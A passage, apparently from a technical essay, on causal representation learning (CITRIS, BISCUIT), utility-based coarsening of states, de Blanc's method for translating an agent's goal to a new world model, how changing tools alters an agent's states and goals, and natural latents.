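An agent can estimate these probabilities from its own records, as long as its actions depend only on its history and perhaps a random choice. Seeing an action in the records then implies the same about what follows as performing it. This may not work with another agent's records. If a doctor chose treatments partly by how ill patients looked, and the records leave out their appearance, then the treatment carries information about the patient, as the factory sticker did about the lamp.

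### The part of a variable that interventions reach

These definitions take observations as given and group histories. An agent with a camera must also find variables, such as an object's position, in unlabelled pixels. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding variables in sequences of images during which someone intervenes on the scene. The learner knows which variables each intervention targets but not the values it gives them.

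The theory starts from a limit on what can be learned. If two variables always receive interventions together, or never receive any, then in some systems no learner can tell them apart. In one example, a ball moves in two dimensions with equal random variation in each. Left–right and up–down axes describe its movement well, but any two perpendicular diagonals describe it equally well. Only an intervention that affects movement along one axis and not the other could give a learner reason to prefer one pair of axes.

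Even a variable with its own interventions may be only partly recoverable. Lippe and colleagues describe a ball that moves freely within one of two boxes. Only an intervention can move it to the other box, and the ball then keeps the same position relative to the box. Suppose the boxes are side by side, each 10 centimeters wide, and x is the ball's distance from the left end of the left-hand box. A ball at 13 is in the right-hand box, 3 centimeters from its left wall, and the intervention moves it to 3. The ball can be described by x alone, or by its box, b, and its position within the box, x′. The intervention affects only b, so nothing in the data shows whether x′ belongs to the same variable as b.

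The minimal causal variable is the part of a variable that the intervention affects, here b. To define it, Lippe and colleagues consider every way of splitting the variable into an affected part and an unaffected part that together determine the whole. Given the variable's causes at the previous moment, the unaffected part must be independent of whether anyone intervened. Given those causes and whether anyone intervened, the two parts must be independent of each other. At least one such split always exists, because the affected part can contain everything. The minimal causal variable is the affected part under the split that puts as much information as possible in the unaffected part. If the intervention also moved the ball within its box, the minimal causal variable would be the whole of x.

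The arrows between variables can also depend on the interventions. If a variable has three components, each with different causes, and a soft intervention changes only the first, the minimal causal variable has only the first component's causes. The other components' causes are missing from the graph.

The main theorem shows when a learner can find these parts. The learner's model turns each image into a list of numbers without losing information, and assigns each number either to one of the variables or to a leftover group. It predicts a variable's next numbers using only the whole previous list and whether someone intervened on that variable. Many such models may fit the data equally well, so among the best-fitting ones, Lippe and colleagues choose the model with the most information in its leftover group. They prove that each variable's numbers then contain exactly its minimal causal variable,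 and the leftover group contains everything else.

The theorem assumes that variables affect each other only from one moment to the next, that the rules stay the same, and that each image determines the variables. It also requires that interventions on one variable never be a fixed function of those on another. Independent interventions meet this condition, and interventions on one variable at a time also meet it if they are mixed with periods of no intervention.

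CITRIS implements this with neural networks. Lippe and colleagues tested it on computer-generated images of objects with seven variables, including the object's position, rotation and color, and on a version of the video game Pong. They measured how much of the variation in the true variables the learned numbers explained, where 1 is perfect. The table gives the score for the matching variable, followed by the average of the highest scores for any other variable, which should be 0. SlowVAE and an adapted version of iVAE are earlier methods.

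| Method | Images of a teapot | Images of seven shapes | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowVAE | 0.65 / 0.20 | 0.61 / 0.23 | 0.61 / 0.17 |
| iVAE (adapted) | 0.78 / 0.21 | 0.80 / 0.29 | 0.91 / 0.04 |
| CITRIS | 0.98 / 0.01 | 0.98 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.04 |

These are strong results, especially since the scoring gave the older methods an advantage by matching each of their numbers to whichever variable it fitted best. But the object images did not test the distinctive part of the theory, because every variable there had perfect interventions, which made the minimal causal variables the same as the true ones. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines a perfect intervention as one that cuts a variable off from its usual causes while allowing its new value to be random.

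Pong was a better test, because nobody intervened on the score. CITRIS correctly put the score in the leftover group, along with everything else the interventions did not directly change. The score matters most to a player, however, and a player can change it by hitting the ball, but only through other variables and over several moments. The minimal causal variables describe what an intervention changes immediately, whereas the test on sequences keeps the score in the agent's states because the agent will see it on the screen.

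### Learning from actions without labels

CITRIS needs someone to specify which variables each intervention targets, so it presupposes an answer to the question that divided Sofia and Omar. Later work relaxed this requirement. Nobody can learn causal variables and a causal model from low-level data such as pixels if the data are purely observational. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, by Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, proves that, under mild assumptions, a learner can identify both from pairs of samples taken before and after random, unknown interventions, without further labels. In *BISCUIT* (2023), by Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, the learner is closer to an agent's situation because it knows only what the agent did, for example how a robot arm moved. It assumes that each variable has one mechanism for when the agent affects it and another for when the agent does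 not, and works out which actions affect which variables.

The ball that moves in two dimensions shows why this helps. Suppose one action pushes it right, another pushes it up by the same amount, and a third does both. Its average position along the left–right axis takes two values, depending on whether it is pushed right, and the same is true of the up–down axis. Along a diagonal, the average takes three values, because the ball may receive no push, one push or two. A model that allows each variable only two mechanisms therefore rules out the diagonals as variables.

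No two variables may respond to exactly the same set of actions, or to exactly opposite sets. If the effects are varied enough and do not depend on the state of the scene, ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 actions are enough to meet this condition for K variables, where the brackets mean rounding down. For example, seven variables need four actions. One of the four can be doing nothing, because the other three can be combined in seven different ways to affect a variable. The number may be much larger if an action's effect depends on the state, as when a robot arm moves an object only if the arm hits it.

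This is encouraging, because an agent could derive variables from the actions it can take, without anyone's labels. But those actions determine which variables it gets. If every action that moves a cup also moves its saucer, the guarantee no longer covers the cup and saucer as separate variables.

Practical results are much weaker than the theorems. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) built a test from a real optical tunnel with a colored light source, two rotating polarizers and a camera. The tunnel's five controls were the true variables. Following the assumptions of CITRIS, they intervened on at most one control at a time and recorded which. On the same scale as before, the score for the matching variable was 0.09, and the highest score for any other variable was 0.62. With simulated images in place of the camera's,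 the scores were 0.12 and 0.64, so noise in the real images can't be the main explanation.

The images did contain the information, since a simple network trained with the true settings could predict them from the images. Gamella and colleagues could not determine why CITRIS failed, and do not rule out its architecture or too little data. They used the version of CITRIS without a pretrained image encoder. They also left out a check against the true variables that the original study had used to select models, reasoning that nobody would have it in practice. The two other methods they tested, from different branches of the field, did not consistently recover the controls either.

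*Causal Representation Learning for Instantaneous and Temporal Effects in Interactive Systems* extends the method to effects that happen faster than the camera records. *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning* (2026) also extends it, using CITRIS as a component, but assumes that interventions can reach every variable at any time. That assumption excludes minimal causal variables, the case that matters most for an agent with a limited set of actions.

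### Coarsening by what the agent wants

Even with a fixed list of actions, a partition by effects may draw distinctions that nobody needs. David Kinney and David Watson argue in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* that the grouping should also depend on the agent's goals. Their example is a person deciding whether to smoke. The table shows their invented probabilities for the person's age at death, and the expected utility of each choice, the average of the person's utilities weighted by those probabilities.

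| Choice | Before 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 2.6% | 25% | 69.8% | 2.6% | 1,772 |
| Another brand | 2.4% | 25% | 70.2% | 2.4% | 1,729 |
| No smoking | 0.1% | 5% | 94.8% | 0.1% | 1,947 |

Chalupka and colleagues' method puts the two kinds of cigarette in different cells because their effects differ by a few tenths of a percentage point. It also merges dying before 50 with living to 90, because the two are equally likely under every choice. Kinney and Watson consider both results mistakes.

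Kinney and Watson's rule puts two choices in the same cell if both have the highest expected utility or if neither does. The two kinds of cigarette therefore share a cell, and not smoking has its own. Two outcomes share a cell if the person values them equally whichever choice is made, so early and late deaths are in different cells. Kinney and Watson also prove a counterpart of the Causal Coarsening Theorem for choices. Except in a set of cases with measure zero, choices with the same expected utility in the observational data also share a cell under their rule, so one experiment per observed group is enough.

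A reanalysis of the El Niño data considered an imaginary agent that strongly prefers a sea temperature near 26°C. The algorithm was set to find four groups of wind patterns, as in the original study, but this time only one was clearly distinct, an extreme version of the westerly wind along the equator that goes with El Niño. An agent with these preferences has little reason to distinguish the others.

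Kinney and Watson anticipate the objection that their method trivialises the problem because it returns an arbitrary agent's interests rather than a fact about the climate. They reply that discovery is always goal-oriented, including the discovery of which large-scale states a system has. The reply is reasonable as a description of science, since somebody chose to study sea temperatures, but their rule goes much further than choosing an outcome. It sorts choices into at most two cells, the best and the rest. A poisoned cigarette would share a cell with an ordinary one, and if not smoking became impossible, the partition would give no guidance about what to do instead. The rule also separates trivially different choices whenever one of them is the best.

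### Translating a goal needs states that do not depend on it

Such a partition can still be useful to an agent with a fixed model and a fixed goal. It cannot help de Blanc's agent, which has to restate its goal after adopting a new model of physics. Grouping the new model's states by Kinney and Watson's rule requires the utility of every combination of action and outcome in that model. The agent doesn't have those utilities until it has translated its goal, so it cannot use the cells to do the translation.

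The agent could form the cells before changing its model and keep them afterwards. It would then remember, for example, that not smoking was best, but not why. If the new model predicts that some cigarettes are harmless, the agent can't tell from the old cells whether the person avoided smoking to live longer or because of the smell.

The partition by action sequences has no such problem. A plan's expected utility is the sum, over all possible series of observations, of each series' probability times its utility. Equivalent histories give the same probabilities, so a plan has the same expected utility after either one, whatever the utilities are. A cigarette company that cares only about brands and a doctor who cares only about lifespans can therefore use the same cells, provided that both observe brands and lifespans. Under Kinney and Watson's rule, the company and the doctor would have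 different cells. However, the partition by action sequences is guaranteed to work only for goals about what the agent will observe, and de Blanc found such goals unsatisfactory.

### What a limited agent misses

The repertoire has several advantages as an intervention set. An agent can test whether two situations are equivalent by acting in them, although it can never finish testing every sequence of actions. Nobody has to decide whether moving the moon is possible in some wider sense, because an agent that can't move it has no such action in its repertoire. If the navigator and the Newtonian sail the same ship and their models correctly predict the results of everything they can do with it, both models give the same cells. Including sequences also makes the choice of elementary actions matter less, as it did for the players with the urn.

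The disadvantage is that an agent that can do and see little will have few states. For example, a heating controller might only be able to turn a boiler on or off and read a thermometer in the hall. In one micro-state, somebody is asleep in a cold bedroom upstairs, and in another the house is empty. If the hall warms and cools in the same way in both, they share a cell, and a utility function defined on the controller's cells must assign them equal utility. But switching the boiler off harms someone only in the first, so the controller's states leave out an effect of its actions that people care about.

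The controller's goal should distinguish an occupied house from an empty one even if the controller cannot detect the difference. The distinction does not help the controller plan, since it could not act differently in the two cases. But a builder who wants it to keep residents comfortable would want it to value a motion sensor, and it has a reason to do so only if its goal already includes the distinction.

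Using the residents' comfort as the outcome, instead of the thermometer reading, separates the two micro-states without adding an action. But the controller never observes their comfort, so it can no longer check the partition. The outcome also now comes from the builder's concerns, as it does for Kinney and Watson, though less completely, because the builder chooses what to measure but the cells still depend on how the house responds.

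An agent with rich sensors has the opposite problem. If a household robot's observations are full camera images, two rooms that differ only in their wallpaper belong in different cells, because the robot will see the wallpaper again. Its partition may contain millions of distinctions that matter to nobody and still not reflect whether the person on the sofa is in pain.

Builders could define states by the actions they can take themselves, instead of those the agent can take. A person can go upstairs and open the bedroom door, so the occupied house and the empty one are different states for that person. This definition captures many of the differences people care about, but it misses any that nobody's actions would reveal. It also raises the question of whose actions to include, since a doctor with a blood test can distinguish two patients whom a relative at the bedside cannot.

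## When an agent's actions change together with its world model

So far, each agent has had a fixed list of actions. But an agent that adopts a better world model often gains or loses abilities at about the same time. A warehouse robot may get new software and a new gripper in the same week, and a chemist who learns what acids do starts using them. The old and new states then differ both because the model changed and because the available actions changed. De Blanc's method for translating a goal handles the change of model but assumes that the actions stay the same.

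### Matching states by what the actions do

De Blanc represents the agent's world by a model with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent chooses an action, the model moves to a state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. The model consists of a table Tˣ for each action x, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state, and a table A, which gives the probability of each reading in each state.

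The agent has an old model, O₀, with a utility function on its states, and a new model, O₁, which it believes to be more accurate. The method looks for a map φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the expected utility of the old states under that distribution. φ should not depend on how the states are labeled. If the two models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should come close to doing so.

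To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second one, φ⁻¹, which goes from old states to new ones and need not be an exact inverse. He then compares two ways of predicting what an action does from a new state. The first uses the new model directly. The second translates the new state into old states with φ, applies the old model, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The two predictions should agree for every action, and so should the corresponding pair that starts from an old state. This condition is an approximate form of bisimulation between the two models.

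He measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, this is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q).

It is zero if P and Q are identical, and infinite if Q rules out something that can happen under P. For a whole table, he adds up the divergences for all the starting states. He chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

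where the sum runs over the agent's actions. The last two terms, which make the sensor readings agree, follow his description in words. (His printed formula has an extra map in each of them, and the tables then have the wrong dimensions to multiply.)

### A corridor with a fifth square

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor that the agent believes has four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays in place if it tries to go past an end. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

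His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several solutions that no small step could improve, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

| New square | Old counterpart | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | square 1 | 0 |
| 2 | square 2 | 0 |
| 3 | square 2 or square 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | square 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | square 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore still stand at the right end, as intuition suggests. If the old utilities had risen steadily from 0 to 3 along the corridor, the middle square would have received about 1.5, halfway between its neighbors.

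The match is imperfect. In the new model, moving right from the middle square always takes the agent to square 4, but the detour through the old model gives square 4 a probability of only 0.36 and square 5 a probability of 0.50. The penalty is log₂(1/0.36), or about 1.5 bits. No pair of maps removes all such penalties, because crossing the corridor takes three steps in one model and four in the other. De Blanc remarks that translating a state and then translating it back nearly recovers it, which is true of the two ends, but the middle square comes back as itself only 28 per cent of the time.

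In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter agrees that the problem is important but thinks it involves so many hard philosophical questions that looking for specific algorithms is "doomed or at least highly premature". Another finds much of the method unmotivated and asks why it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric. The paper treats each model's own predictions as the true side, but it gives no reason for preferring this measure to others. The choice hardly matters in the corridor, where the sensor identifies the right end, so any sensible measure would match the two right ends.

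A more serious worry is that the agent may have evidence about φ that is not used in the objective. Suppose it discovered the fifth square by measuring the corridor, and found that the squares were shorter than it had thought. If we match squares by position, new square 4 lies between 60 and 80 per cent of the way along, while the old right-hand square began at 75 per cent. A quarter of new square 4 therefore lies in the old goal square, so its utility is 0.25 instead of 0. Neither this map nor the one that matches squares by what the actions do there is plainly wrong.

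### Actions that the old model lacks

De Blanc assumes that the sets of actions and sensor readings are fixed properties of the agent's body, and he leaves the case of replaced motors and sensors to anyone who wants to extend the method. Such replacements are a problem because his formula compares T₁ˣ with T₀ˣ for each action x. If the agent gains an action, the old model has no table for it, so the action adds no term to the sum.

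Suppose the corridor still has four squares and the agent gains a third action, going through a door. If two new models differ only in which square the door opens from, every pair of maps has the same total for both, so the method gives no basis for translating the models differently.

Now suppose the door leads to a side room that the agent can enter only by this action. Inside, moving left or right does nothing, and the sensor shows neither end.

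| Place | Move left | Move right | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| left end | stays | moves | left end |
| middle squares | moves | moves | neither end |
| right end | moves | stays | right end |
| side room | stays | stays | neither end |

No old square corresponds to the side room, but φ has to map the room to old squares because the objective includes terms for moving left and right inside it. φ must give some weight to the middle squares, because otherwise the detour would rule out the actual sensor reading and the penalty would be infinite. But in a middle square, both moves take the agent somewhere else. The penalty is also infinite unless φ⁻¹ sometimes sends an old square to the side room, so the method has to treat part of the old corridor as the side room, which the old model did not contain.

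Whatever the mixture, the room's utility is an average of the old utilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. The translation therefore cannot give the room a lower utility than an ordinary square, even if it contains a furnace that would destroy the robot, or a higher utility than the right end, even if it contains something better than anything in the corridor. The method also cannot distinguish two side rooms that differ only in what another new action does there, because swapping them leaves the total unchanged. For example, pressing a button might turn on a lamp in one room and start a fire in the other.

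De Blanc closes by suggesting that programmers might specify utilities for only some states of a single model and have the agent generalise to the rest. This would leave the side room's utility open instead of forcing it into the old range, but the agent would need a rule for generalising.

A replaced motor can cause a different problem, because the formula pairs actions by name. Suppose a technician refits the robot's motors and sensor back to front, in a corridor that still has four squares. "Left" now moves the robot towards the end that used to be on its right, where the sensor now reports the left end. If φ matches each square with its mirror image, all the predictions agree and the total is zero, but the robot's goal has moved to the opposite end of the corridor. If its owner wanted it at the old right end because the charging socket is there, the translated goal takes it away from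 the socket.

De Blanc expects that in practice, before an agent is turned on, the programmer's utility function would be translated to every model the agent might adopt. This is possible only if the programmer knows what actions the agent will have, but companies add tools to agents that are already in use. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI announced ChatGPT agent, which let ChatGPT operate websites on a user's behalf, an ability previously offered in a separate product called Operator. ChatGPT could then make purchases that it could previously only recommend.

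### Gaining, losing and exchanging tools

The lamp with four micro-states shows how such changes affect a goal even when the model of the lamp stays the same. Suppose an agent can leave the lamp alone or replace its battery. The agent's three cells are the working lamp, the lamp that only needs a battery, and the lamps with a broken wire. The owner assigns them utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.

If the agent gains a soldering iron, the last cell splits in two. A lamp with a charged battery and a broken wire now needs only one repair, while a lamp with both faults needs two. Both new cells can inherit the old cell's utility of 0 because they lie inside it. Whether this is right depends on why the owner chose the old utilities. If the owner chose 0.6 because the agent could make the lamp work in one step, a lamp that only needs soldering should now get 0.6 too. If the owner chose it because the lamp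 had a sound wire, and dislikes soldered ones, 0 is still correct. The old utilities are compatible with both reasons.

Losing a tool can merge cells with different utilities. Suppose the agent has both tools and the owner gives 0.6 to a lamp with a charged battery and a broken wire, and 0 to a lamp with both faults. If the agent loses the soldering iron, the two kinds of lamp share a cell. The cell's average utility is 0.3 if they are equally common and 0.54 if nine in ten have a charged battery. An agent that can exchange such a lamp for something worth 0.4 would do so in the first case but not in the second.

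An average of this kind is sensible as long as it describes what the agent expects, since the agent's utility for an unknown lamp should depend on which lamps are common. It causes problems if it replaces the original numbers and becomes the goal. If the shop later receives lamps that mostly have both faults, the agent still values them at 0.54. If the agent gets its soldering iron back, the two cells separate but each has the value 0.54, so the owner's distinction between them is lost.

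An agent that exchanges one tool for another, such as batteries for a soldering iron, has both problems. Neither tool's partition is finer than the other's, so the new cells cannot simply inherit utilities from the old ones. We can treat the exchange as a gain and a loss, but the result depends on which comes first. The table assumes that all four lamps are equally common.

| Lamp | Utility before | Iron arrives, then batteries go | Batteries go, then iron arrives |
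|---|---|---|---|
| working | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| flat battery, intact wire | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| charged battery, broken wire | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| flat battery, broken wire | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If the agent loses the batteries before it gets the soldering iron, it can only leave lamps alone, so all three dark lamps share a cell with an average utility of 0.2. The soldering iron then splits the cell, and both parts inherit 0.2. If the iron arrives first, the agent briefly has all four cells, and only the two lamps with flat batteries merge when the batteries are lost. Two agents with the same original goal and the same final tools would value the same lamps differently because their tools changed in a different order.

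### When the micro-states change too

All of these comparisons relied on the four lamps being the same before and after, but a new model may describe the lamp differently. Suppose the old model distinguishes a charged battery from a flat one, while the new model distinguishes full, low and empty. The new model also predicts that a low battery will light the lamp for about a minute. If the agent's only action is to press the switch and the outcome is whether the lamp lights, the new cells are {full, low} and {empty}.

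One partition is finer than another only if both divide the same set, so we need a map from the new micro-states to the old ones before we can compare the two partitions. If "low" corresponds to "charged", the partitions are the same. If it corresponds to "flat", the old cells become {full} and {low, empty}, and neither partition is finer. So whether the agent's states have changed depends on the map.

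De Blanc's φ could supply this map, but it is determined by the actions that both models describe, so the fewer actions they share, the less constrained it is. If the corridor agent kept its sensor but had entirely new motors, only the sensor terms would remain. Those terms match the ends correctly, but any new middle square could be matched to either old middle square, or to any mixture of them, without changing the total. Changing the actions therefore changes the states on each side and also removes evidence about how to match them.

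### Choosing a list that stays the same

One remedy is to let the agent plan with its new actions but evaluate states with its old intervention set. A lamp agent that gains a soldering iron would plan with four cells and evaluate with three. If an agent loses a tool, its model must still predict what the tool would have done, but it doesn't need the tool for that. A robot without a gripper may still know which boxes the gripper could lift. Because the evaluation set stays fixed, the order in which the agent gains and loses tools does not affect its goal.

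The drawback is that the goal assigns equal utility to states that differ only in ways the new actions could reveal or bring about. Consider a robot that vacuums a carpet, with the amount of dust left as the outcome. A bleached carpet and an unbleached one respond to vacuuming in the same way, so they share a cell and have equal utility. This did no harm while the robot could only vacuum. If its owner adds a bleach sprayer, the robot has no reason to avoid ruining the carpet, because its goal still depends only on the old list of actions. The more powerful the new actions are, the more likely they are to cause such changes.

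A second possibility is to use all possible ideal interventions, whether or not the agent can carry them out. This matches Pearl's reading of do(obesity), which he calls a "virtual intervention" on his blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*. Buying or losing a soldering iron then does not change the set of interventions, since the set always includes setting the wire to "intact".

Using ideal interventions removes the dependence on tools but not on the model, because an ideal intervention sets a variable and a new model has new variables. An agent that knows classical physics can list interventions on the exact position and velocity of every atom, but in quantum theory an atom cannot have both exactly. Adopting quantum theory therefore changes the agent's list just when its goal needs a stable one. The list is also very long, so someone must assign utilities to many cells that no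 one will ever have reason to distinguish.

A third option is to start from the interests of the people whose goal it is. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, proposes that an intervention is well defined if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it. The effects of interest are then chosen before the list of interventions. The owner of the carpet wants to walk on it, look at it and perhaps sell it. Bleached and unbleached carpets respond differently to being put up for sale, so they are in different cells whatever tools the robot has.

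This approach also helps with φ, because if de Blanc's sum ran over the owner's actions instead of the robot's, replacing the robot's motors would remove no terms from it. People describe their actions in everyday language, and any adequate physics has to predict what happens when somebody opens a window or sits on a sofa. But the old model must already contain predictions for those actions. If the owner's list included opening every door in the house, the old model would have needed predictions about the side room. If nobody had thought of that door, the room would still have been missing from the model.

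People's lists change too. Someone who buys an air monitor can distinguish rooms that were the same to them the day before. But these lists change when what people know or can do changes, not whenever a manufacturer updates the robot.

The remaining idea is to keep only states that are stable across many intervention sets. For the lamp, suppose the sets are "leave alone and replace the battery" and "leave alone and repair the wire". The only distinction that neither set erases is between the working lamp and the three dark ones. The goal of having a lamp that lights therefore still applies when the agent's tools change, but the goal of having one that is easy to repair does not.

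However, if every set of actions contains "leave alone" and one set contains nothing else, the states that are stable under every set are exactly the cells of the observational partition. These are the states that someone who never intervenes would use. In the factory example, lamps with green stickers and lamps with red stickers would be in different states.

### Natural latents after an intervention

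The most developed proposal for stable states is the natural latent, a variable that accounts for all the dependence between two parts of the data and can be determined from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem concerns a single probability distribution and does not include actions. An intervention usually changes the distribution, so a variable that is a natural latent when nobody acts may not be one afterwards.

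Their example of a die with an unknown bias shows when a natural latent survives a change. Divide 1,000 rolls into two batches of 500. The bias is approximately a natural latent, since each batch gives nearly the same estimate of it, and once we know the bias, one batch gives no further information about the other. If somebody swaps the die for another before the first roll, the bias may have a different value, but both conditions still hold. If somebody swaps it between the batches, we can no longer estimate the second die's bias from the first batch, and no single bias explains both.

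Temperature behaves the same way. Putting a container of gas in a water bath changes the temperature of every chunk together, so you can still infer the temperature of the rest from any one chunk. Heating one end with a flame gives the chunks different temperatures until the gas settles. A natural latent therefore remains a natural latent under actions that change its value for all the parts at once, but not under actions that affect the parts separately. An agent that can only use a water bath can describe the gas with one number, but it needs more numbers once it can also heat one end with a flame.

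Even an action of the harmless kind can spoil a latent that is only approximately natural. In an example by Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. If every bias is equally likely, knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins whose probability of heads is within about 0.03 of one half. If someone files the coin until it is almost perfectly fair, the two majorities agree only about half the time, and the uncertainty rises to nearly 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes.

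*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* contains a theorem about weighted mixtures of distributions over the same variables. If a latent is natural under the mixture and stays natural when the weights change, it is natural under each distribution separately. The theorem can serve as a test across several interventions if we take each distribution to be the result of one of the agent's actions, and its weight to be how often the agent takes that action. One reader gives the example of a trading firm that averages several models of share prices. If "market conditions" are a natural latent for the average, however the firm weights its models, then every model takes market conditions into account.

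If the latent must remain natural under all possible weights, the theorem is trivial, since all the weight could be on one action. A more useful version requires only that the error not change when the weights shift slightly. The post then bounds the error under each distribution. For the condition that each part determines the latent, the bound is the mixture's error divided by the distribution's weight. If the mixture has an error of 0.01 bits, an action the agent takes half the time has an error of at most 0.02 bits. For an action it takes once in a thousand times, the bound is 10 bits, which is often no guarantee. An action the agent has just gained has a weight of zero, so it has no bound, just as it has no term in de Blanc's objective.

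The agents must also agree very closely about the distribution itself. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a cable for sending a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the cable works and its output copies its input, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and its output is unrelated to its input. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, which is small compared with a million. But Alice's natural latent is the whole message, and Bob's is empty.

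Repairing the cable could have the same effect as a change of opinion. If Bob gains the ability to repair it, his natural latent after the repair is the whole message too. One commenter on the post proposes that a measure of the distance between two agents' models should account for interventions, because good abstractions are meant to help an agent control the world. On such a measure, Alice's and Bob's models would be far apart on what happens when they leave the cable alone, but would agree on what happens after a repair.

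The post's partial remedy is to build the latent by redrawing each part of the data at random given the others. Alice's and Bob's latents still differ by about a million bits, but their conclusions about the data from a given value of the latent differ by only about 100 bits on average. The post also proves a general bound of this kind, which weakens as the number of variables grows. In the online discussion of their later paper, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their theorems are not always robust when agents agree only approximately about what they observe, and mention another version of the theory that avoids the problem.

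Exact natural latents are rare even when agents' actions don't change. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* considers two copies of a coin toss. If they always match, the toss is an exact natural latent. If one copy is replaced by a fresh toss one time in a hundred, the copies still share 0.955 bits of information, but no informative variable can be computed with certainty from each copy separately. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* shows that when two noisy measurements follow a bell curve and are almost identical, no latent brings both errors below about a fifth of a bit. Translation by natural latents therefore nearly always needs a tolerance, and an action that makes one agent's measurements noisier can change how large that tolerance has to be.

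There may also be no natural latent for what people care about. In the discussion with Wentworth and Lorell, a commenter suggests that an AI system could gather information, and that people could then read off the variable they care about from the system's own latent. The commenter adds that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not come close to determining. In the house with a thermometer in the hall, for example, the temperature reading does not determine whether somebody is asleep in the cold bedroom. A motion sensor would help, but it would also change what the controller observes, and therefore the distribution on which any natural latent depends.
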